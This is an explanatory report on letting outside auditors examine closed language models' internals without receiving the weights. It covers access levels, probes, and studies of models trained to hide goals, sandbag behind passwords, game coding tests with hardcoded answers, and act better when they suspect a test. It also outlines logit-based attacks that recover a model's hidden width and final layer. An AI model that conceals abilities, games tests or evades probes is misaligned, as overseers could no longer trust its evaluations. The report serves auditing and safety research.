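# Giving external auditors access to model internals without releasing weights

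## What does it mean to look inside a model without holding its weights?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of a company's claims about one, against criteria fixed beforehand. The model's developer can run such checks itself. Outsiders trust an audit more when an independent person or organization does it, but the developer and the auditor must then agree on what the auditor may see.

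Developers of the leading closed models let outsiders type in text and read the reply. They do not hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The model also computes many intermediate numbers as it produces a reply, and an auditor can learn from these without having a copy of the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the debate over access as an unresolved tug-of-war in which auditors want more access and companies resist on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy.

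### From a sentence to an answer

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In this example there might be five tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers in each list.

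The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to each token's list. First, an attention block adds some information from the tokens before it, so the list for "is" now includes information about "France" and "capital". A feed-forward block then transforms each list separately and adds the result to that list. The numbers each layer outputs are the activations.

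After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more table to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with "Paris" at 5, "Lyon" at 2 and "located" at 1, softmax would give them 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The model picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the run for the next.

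*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an open model with 32 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers per token. If we count one list per token per layer, five tokens produce 5 × 32 × 4,096 = 655,360 activations, but the user sees only one word.

The weights are the numbers in the embedding table, the matrices inside every attention and feed-forward block, and the final table that produces the logits. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text, whereas the model computes new activations each time. Auditors also use gradients, which measure how much an output, such as the logit for "Paris", would rise or fall if some other number changed slightly. Gradients with respect to the input show how sensitive the prediction is to each token, while gradients with respect to the weights show which way to adjust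 them during training. Model internals are the weights, activations, gradients and anything else inside the model that is not part of its answer.

### A probe in three numbers

One of the simplest tools for reading activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer and estimates the probability that some property is present, for instance that the reply is a lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the formula for detecting deception:

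P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and w is a list of coefficients of the same length, which are part of the probe and are not the model's weights. The dot means "multiply the lists pair by pair and add the products", and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer had only three activations and the probe's coefficients were w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) with b = −0.5. A reply that produces h = (2, −1, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the estimated chance of a lie is 73%. Another reply with h = (0.2, 1, 0.4) gives 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0. Adding b gives −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38. The auditor chooses the threshold between 0 and 1 that flags a reply as a possible lie.

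To find w and b, the auditor needs texts with known labels, say a thousand lies and a thousand honest replies. The model processes them, the auditor records the activations, and a fitting procedure picks the w and b that best separate the two groups. A cruder method in *Beyond Liars' Bench* skips the fitting and uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as w. Neither method changes the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage, keeps the language model frozen and trains only the probes, which read six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. A probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 numbers and is small enough to email.

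### Using the weights and possessing them

Computing h requires the weights, but the developer can do it on the auditor's behalf. The developer can run the auditor's text and send back the activations, or the auditor can send w and b and get back a single score. Most other checks on internals can be divided the same way. For steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run to change the model's behaviour, the auditor supplies the vector. For an attack that uses gradients to find an input that makes the model fail, the developer's machines can compute the gradients. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can also be done remotely. OpenAI has offered it for GPT-3.5 through an online interface, so customers have changed the model's weights without seeing them.

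In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call the general form of this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of audit techniques, this access allows every test that having the weights would allow.

That comparison assumes a very good interface. Casper and colleagues say that designing one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure is an open research area. They also point out that a rule against sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone from rebuilding a model. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, while sharing certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters.

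The idea of controlled use without release goes back to *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), which was more about deployment in general than audits. The developer arranges "controlled, arm's length interactions" with the model, so that people can use its safe capabilities without the dangerous ones spreading. The developer has to restrict what users do and also stop them from modifying the model to get around the restrictions. Later writers on audits adopted the term "structured access" for interfaces that give evaluators more access than ordinary customers get.

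### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues borrowed their vocabulary from software testing and added two terms of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to any input the auditor chooses | Test questions, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internals through a restricted interface, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Finer measurement, attacks guided by probabilities |
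| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, with no copying | Probes, steering, gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The whole model, weights included | The same, plus copying |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box information can accompany any of the other levels of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the list beyond training records to logs of the company's computing use, board minutes and staff interviews. Some of this information saves auditors time. For example, the developer can supply fine-tuning settings that work, which an auditor could otherwise spend weeks finding.

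Writers define "grey-box" and "black-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues count seeing a model's written chain of reasoning as grey-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and tool records available to a business that deploys another company's model and cannot see the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" in an audit report unless the report also lists what the auditor could see and do.

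### How much is enough?

By early 2024, the known voluntary audits of leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access, which Casper and colleagues argue is too weak a basis for an audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can miss failures with unusual triggers. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off, are a standard example. A developer who knows the test questions can also patch the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even a long run of clean replies cannot rule out a failure.

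Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's opinions, as an example of what access to internals might add. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare many replies. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier on them to detect whether the user has revealed a political side. If no classifier works, the model probably has no internal record of the user's politics to act on. That would be better evidence than any number of replies, though only as good as the classifiers the auditor tried, and they concede that the methods are imperfect.

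Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, look for the minimum access an auditor needs. They consider access to the training data, to the training procedure, and to the model's architecture without its weights, and find each insufficient because many different models can come out of the same data, procedure or architecture. Only the trained model shows how the product behaves, so they conclude that black-box access to it is the necessary minimum. They compare this to crash-testing a car, whereas access to the weights would be like inspecting every component. Black-box access exposes few trade secrets and still works when the developer changes the design. Broader access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which could weaken the company's competitive edge or help bad actors exploit the system's weaknesses.

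Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems, mainly about how much access to start from and therefore who has to argue for a change. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not enough for every audit. To decide what else an audit needs, they propose treating it as a hypothesis test, first fixing the claim and the tolerable error rate and then working out what evidence the test requires. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the stakes call for more scrutiny.

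Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice is reasonable for their main case, a tool that scores job applicants. It is much less reliable for a language model that can recognise when it is being tested. Goyal and colleagues mention this development as a reason to check audit evidence for manipulation.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for dangerous capability tests, which a contract could refer to. Each level covers the model, the information that comes with it and the time allowed.

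- **AL1** is black-box. The evaluator queries the model before release, reads its chain of reasoning, and can use snapshots from training and a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests. The company supplies basic facts such as the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and allows at least 20 business days.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, and the responses of the safety filters. The company also describes its own test methods in detail.
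- **AL3** adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, along with a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

An auditor who wants to run probes freely thus needs AL3. Charnock and colleagues use their own interpretation to match the levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. They thought the leading companies could clearly provide AL2. They called AL3 experimental because, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. By November, Goyal and colleagues described a small group of embedded assessors, auditors who work inside a developer's systems for a period, as having significant access.

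### What has to stay protected

Most of the debate is about protecting the developer's weights, but a good arrangement must also protect the auditor's tests and the accuracy of the result.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the auditor and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep secret. If the developer sees the auditor's test questions, they can end up in the training data, and the next model will score well because it has already seen them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one, since every question sent to a developer's servers might leak. Secrecy can also make an audit less productive, however. After an early outside audit, Anthropic remarked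 that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that independence may well be worth keeping, even if auditors have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows.

An audit's results may not hold for the model being sold, because a developer could present a different version for testing. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen cars whose software detected an emissions test and changed how the engine's controls behaved. An AI developer would not need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the model throughout. Activations from the wrong model are worthless, however detailed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists access, verification and security as separate capacities, and notes that broad access to a system may conflict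 with keeping it secure.

There are four main routes to an audit that leaves the weights where they are:

- **On-site work:** the auditor uses the model at the developer's premises, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors.
- **Remote execution:** the auditor writes code, the developer runs it on the real model, and only the results travel back.
- **Secure enclaves:** the model and the tests meet in a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read.
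- **Cryptographic proofs:** the developer proves that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else about it.

Brundage and colleagues mainly distinguish between "low-tech" arrangements, which use contracts and locked rooms to let auditors work as trusted insiders at the company, and "high-tech" ones, which reduce how much the parties have to trust each other. Companies could start using low-tech arrangements now, but while the model runs on the developer's own servers, the auditor mostly has to trust that nobody is recording the tests. Enclaves and proofs could give auditors more assurance of this, but Charnock and colleagues expect that both must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

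## What do internals show an auditor that answers do not?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the secret objective of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training by exploiting flaws in how the marks are awarded. They trained the model further to conceal this objective and had teams of people look for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface failed.

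This result supports deeper access but doesn't show which part of that access mattered. Auditors can discover a hidden objective from training data without looking at any activations. The experiment also used only one model, and only one team failed, so skill or luck could explain some of the difference. The same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with AI agents, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agents also uncovered hidden goals. To measure what internals contribute, however, researchers have to vary access to them while holding everything else fixed.

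### Three audits at different levels of access

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a probe the auditor could train. Their probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. Each probe had one block for every level of access. They trained the block for the lowest level first, froze it, then added a block for the next level. They ran every combination of resources 64 times with different random seeds. The scores are lower bounds, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

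The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool recommended 60% of men and 45% of women, its gap would be 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses, and estimated the gap for classifiers outside its training set. Access to internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A fairness gap is a property of outputs, so it makes sense that an auditor who can already see outputs mainly needs more of them.

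In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A company could do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing the nearest input for which the classifier made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. Probes given only predictions had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries.

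Internals raised AUROC a lot here. Averaged over the other two resources, the logit added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Even with these gains, the average was only about 0.69, although probes with more queries did better, up to about 100 queries per model.

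Both audits used tiny classifiers that take five numbers as input, so nobody should expect the same figures for a language model. The second also assumes that the developer supplies genuine activations, but from the wrong input. Detecting fabricated activations would require a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

The third audit, lie detection, used real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of replies labelled as honest or as lies. In the part that Goyal and colleagues used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt asks for a truthful answer or tells the model to deceive. To exclude honest mistakes, a reply counts as a lie only if the model gets the statement wrong when told to deceive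 but right otherwise. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data did not make up for missing internals. The probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no hidden layers, but 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

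The benefit of full access depended heavily on the model. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept improving the score. A regulator who based an access requirement on Gemma would therefore ask for too little access to a model like Mistral.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

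An auditor of a new model rarely knows in advance what sort of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench:

- The model denies knowing an answer after the user has stated a harmful intent.
- Under similar pressure, the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
- The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

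With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, it was no better than chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

More access sometimes made the probes perform worse. For the changed answers, AUROC peaked when the probe had token probabilities and fell modestly when hidden layers were added. More training data could also hurt. When the probes had hidden layers, their performance on new lies held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined, even as their performance on familiar lies kept improving.

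Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The probes could do this without receiving the instruction, because a model's activations for a reply contain information from the text before it, including the system prompt. That clue is missing when nobody has told the model to lie. The results fit this explanation, since the Llama probes' performance dropped least on the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. A near-perfect score on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch a model lying for some other reason.

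Earlier results for probes are also mixed. According to Goyal and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that existing detectors systematically fail on some types of lie, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. They also cite a comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026), in which deception probes with access to internals only weakly outperformed black-box ones. An auditor can therefore hope for the 0.13 gain under good conditions, but cannot count on it in every audit.

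### Models that conceal their abilities

An auditor can check a false statement against the facts, but a model that is sandbagging, or concealing what it can do, gives wrong answers that look just like a weaker model's. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied whether auditors could tell the difference. A red team prepared five models. A blue team of three or four people, who had the weights of every model, had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

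Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The red team made both by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contained a "password". Cedar did this on many kinds of test. Oak did it only on hacking exercises, and its password was the indentation of the text describing the available tools. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might arouse suspicion. In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, and in the second they could also fine-tune the models. The last two columns show how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

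| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly, but wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After another 80 person-hours with fine-tuning, they had classified two correctly. The rules may have exaggerated their confidence, because to win they had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%.

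The deception probes had pointed to Cedar, whose scores were more consistently high across many tests than any other model's. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on this, and they had some good reasons. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, which the team noticed but could not correct for. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. A larger and more varied set would have removed that false alarm.

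The team did avoid one mistake by prompting each model to underperform on purpose and checking whether its probe scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team disregarded its probe. An auditor could run this check on any model without knowing whether it is a sandbagger.

Fine-tuning was more useful than reading activations. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question it struggled with, then measured its performance on the rest of the test. Cedar's scores jumped. The same procedure would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. The method also produced false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The training examples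 have to come from the test in question. Training on other tasks worked against Cedar's broad sandbagging but would miss a narrow sandbagger, and training the models not to refuse requests did not work.

These games were too hard in some ways and too easy in others. The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, as a malicious developer might, which could make it harder to spot than sandbagging that arises by accident. But models with passwords may be unusually easy to unlock by fine-tuning, and the rules stopped the red team from training models to evade probes. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such evasion is possible. They could not estimate error rates because they had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team.

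The blue team had limited time as well as limited access, and real auditors can have even less time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, one of them the same UK institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that more time lets evaluators rerun tests and so reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

### Searching without knowing what to look for

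The blue team knew they were looking for sandbagging, but Sheshadri and colleagues set a more open-ended task with AuditBench, a collection of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour using four different recipes, all of which include training the model not to confess.

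The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questions the target model, uses any extra tool the researchers have given it, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use internals:

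- **Text completion (58.0%)** has the target model continue raw text without the usual chat format.
- **User sampling (53.2%)** has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Prefilling (51.6%)** forces its reply to begin with words that the investigator chooses.

In all three cases, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts. Without those prompts, the same tools did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues class the tools as black-box, but they need more access than a chat window gives, so an auditor of a closed model may have to ask the developer for them.

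The white-box tools did less well. Some read activations, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features people can interpret, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Others steered the model. The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

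Even where internals helped, other methods often got the same result. For example, some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the user discussed specific legislation. On one of these models, chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14, but text completion and prefilling, with varied prompts, each revealed it in 15. None of the white-box tools helped to find another behaviour, favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, which user sampling revealed in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

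The investigator agent was part of the problem. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it hid this by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. AuditBench is therefore stronger evidence that this agent used internals poorly than that internals have little to offer. The hidden behaviours are also a special case, because the researchers instilled them through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually.

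The results fit with the lie-detection experiments because internals are much more useful for answering a specific question than for suggesting which question to ask. Goyal and colleagues had thousands of labelled lies, so they could train probes to detect the pattern of activations associated with lying. The AuditBench agent had no labels and had to come up with the right hypothesis itself.

### Models that suspect a test

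These experiments would be harder to interpret if the models behaved differently because they were being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and it has increased. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models.

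By early 2026, models' suspicion of being tested was hindering outside audits. In January, Apollo tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. However, the model voiced so much suspicion of being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this from the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had the same main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the model's sabotage risk. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR gave a rating of "Uncertain" for its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals.

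*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it suspects a test can make it suspect one, and proposes looking at internal representations instead. Auditors can also read the model's chain of reasoning if the developer shares it, but this reveals the model's suspicions only if the model writes them down.

Internals can show an auditor awareness that a model often leaves out of its written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found unvoiced awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put in writing. In another analysis, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had never mentioned it.

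This awareness also affects behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI jointly edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about whether the model was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic instead suppressed activation vectors associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased.

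Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. It wants outside evaluators to have the following:

- the model's raw chain of reasoning
- fine-tuning
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- activations
- a way to steer the model's awareness of being tested, if the developer's own staff have one

Outsiders should get the same access as the developer's internal evaluators unless the developer can show that they do not need it. Apollo wants more access and, as an evaluator, would benefit from it. But *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, also says that outside evaluators lack the time and model access to test rigorously.

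The evidence supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than Apollo's. A detected rate of 6.5% does not show that awareness is always present, although probes may miss some of it. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot do, but it did not require access to activations. In AuditBench, steering made models admit to faults they did not have, so steering itself may cause a steered model's bad behavior. An auditor could test for this by also steering with unrelated vectors of the same size. Apollo argues, plausibly, that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are, but the work on evading probes suggests that this holds best when developers do not train against the auditor's probes.

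Still, the strongest case for opening internals to auditors is a model that suspects it is being tested and behaves better because of it, without writing down its suspicion. Further replies from the same test will not reveal the problem. In most of the other experiments, the auditor could make at least some progress with more data or better prompts.

### How much to ask for

Auditors who want to measure a fairness gap, or some other average of a model's outputs, would do better to ask for more queries than for internals. To check whether a response belongs to a query, they need logits and activations from several layers, including one near the input. For lie detection, activations from one layer near the output are usually enough, and the developer doesn't have to send all of them. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole response and compressed the result to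 256 numbers. An auditor could ask for those 256 numbers per response and use the effort saved to collect several kinds of lies, holding out at least one kind to test the probe.

To test for hidden abilities, an auditor most needs fine-tuning access and enough time to measure how much harmless models improve from the same training. In an open-ended search, it is better to request raw text completion and prefilling before activations, and the game by Marks and colleagues suggests requesting training data too. Activations can then give the auditor leads to confirm by ordinary questioning.

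To check for evaluation awareness, an auditor needs to both read activations and steer the model, using the version under test. Even full access to the finished model would not let the auditor assess every risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

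## What could leak if outsiders can query the internals?

A developer who lets an auditor read a model's activations, steer the model or fine-tune it has to consider what else the auditor could learn. Even an honest auditor can be a risk, because a thief may find it easier to break into a small audit firm than into the developer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 31 experts, lists less secure copies of sensitive data among attackers' possible routes.

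### What developers stand to lose

The weights are the most important thing that could leak. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Nevo cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

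Many developers also keep a model's architecture and size secret. They usually cite competition and safety, since a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. Their training methods may be even harder to protect, since a method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and some can be partly worked out from the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

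Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one's outputs, which produces an inexpensive copy without anyone stealing the weights. Replies are enough for this, but logits work better because they contain more information.

An audit that uses real conversations could expose user data. Activations contain information about the text that produced them, so removing the text does not make them anonymous. Researchers have reconstructed hidden prompts even from output probabilities.

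Finally, steering or fine-tuning could switch off a model's refusals. An auditor may need to do this to test for dangerous abilities, but could then also ask the model for dangerous help.

These concerns are reasonable, but some apply to customers as much as to auditors. Any customer can collect a model's replies for distillation. A named auditor working under contract, whose queries the developer logs, adds little to that risk. The developer should therefore ask how much more an auditor's access reveals than the ordinary interface does.

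### How logits reveal the last layer

A model's hidden width is the number of activations it computes for each token at each layer. If h is the last list of activations and W is the final matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then:

logits = W·h

The hidden width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each model computes all 32,000 logits from at most 8,192 numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently.

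Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The table shows its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lyon | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| located | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| a | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the logits, but can notice that C equals B minus A in every row. Every list of logits is a combination of W's two columns, so once the outsider has two independent lists, any further list must be a combination of them. The number of independent lists, called the rank, never exceeds 2 however many prompts the outsider tries, which reveals the hidden width.

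The same lists partly reveal W. Side by side, A and B form a matrix Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the final hidden activations (1, 2) and (3, 1). The outsider does not know H, so they can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, or "up to a linear transformation". More queries won't help, because a model with every number in W doubled and every final hidden activation halved would give the same logits.

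Q is still useful because the outsider can write C as −1 times A plus 1 times B, and the coefficients (−1, 1) are a transformed version of the hidden activations for prompt C. An auditor who receives full logits therefore also receives, in effect, the last layer's activations.

### The attacks of 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested this argument on open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Computers round their numbers, so lists that should be exact combinations of each other are slightly off. So they used singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values suddenly drop. This gave the hidden width to within one for five of six models. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

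OpenAI's interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the model's own first choice. After correcting for the bias, they could calculate the difference between each of the four logits and the first choice's logit. They repeated this across the vocabulary and recovered the full set of logits, apart from a shared constant that does not affect the probabilities.

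They tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

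OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and put the cost of such an attack at under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but they guessed the true width was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token. This is much weaker evidence than a width OpenAI had confirmed.

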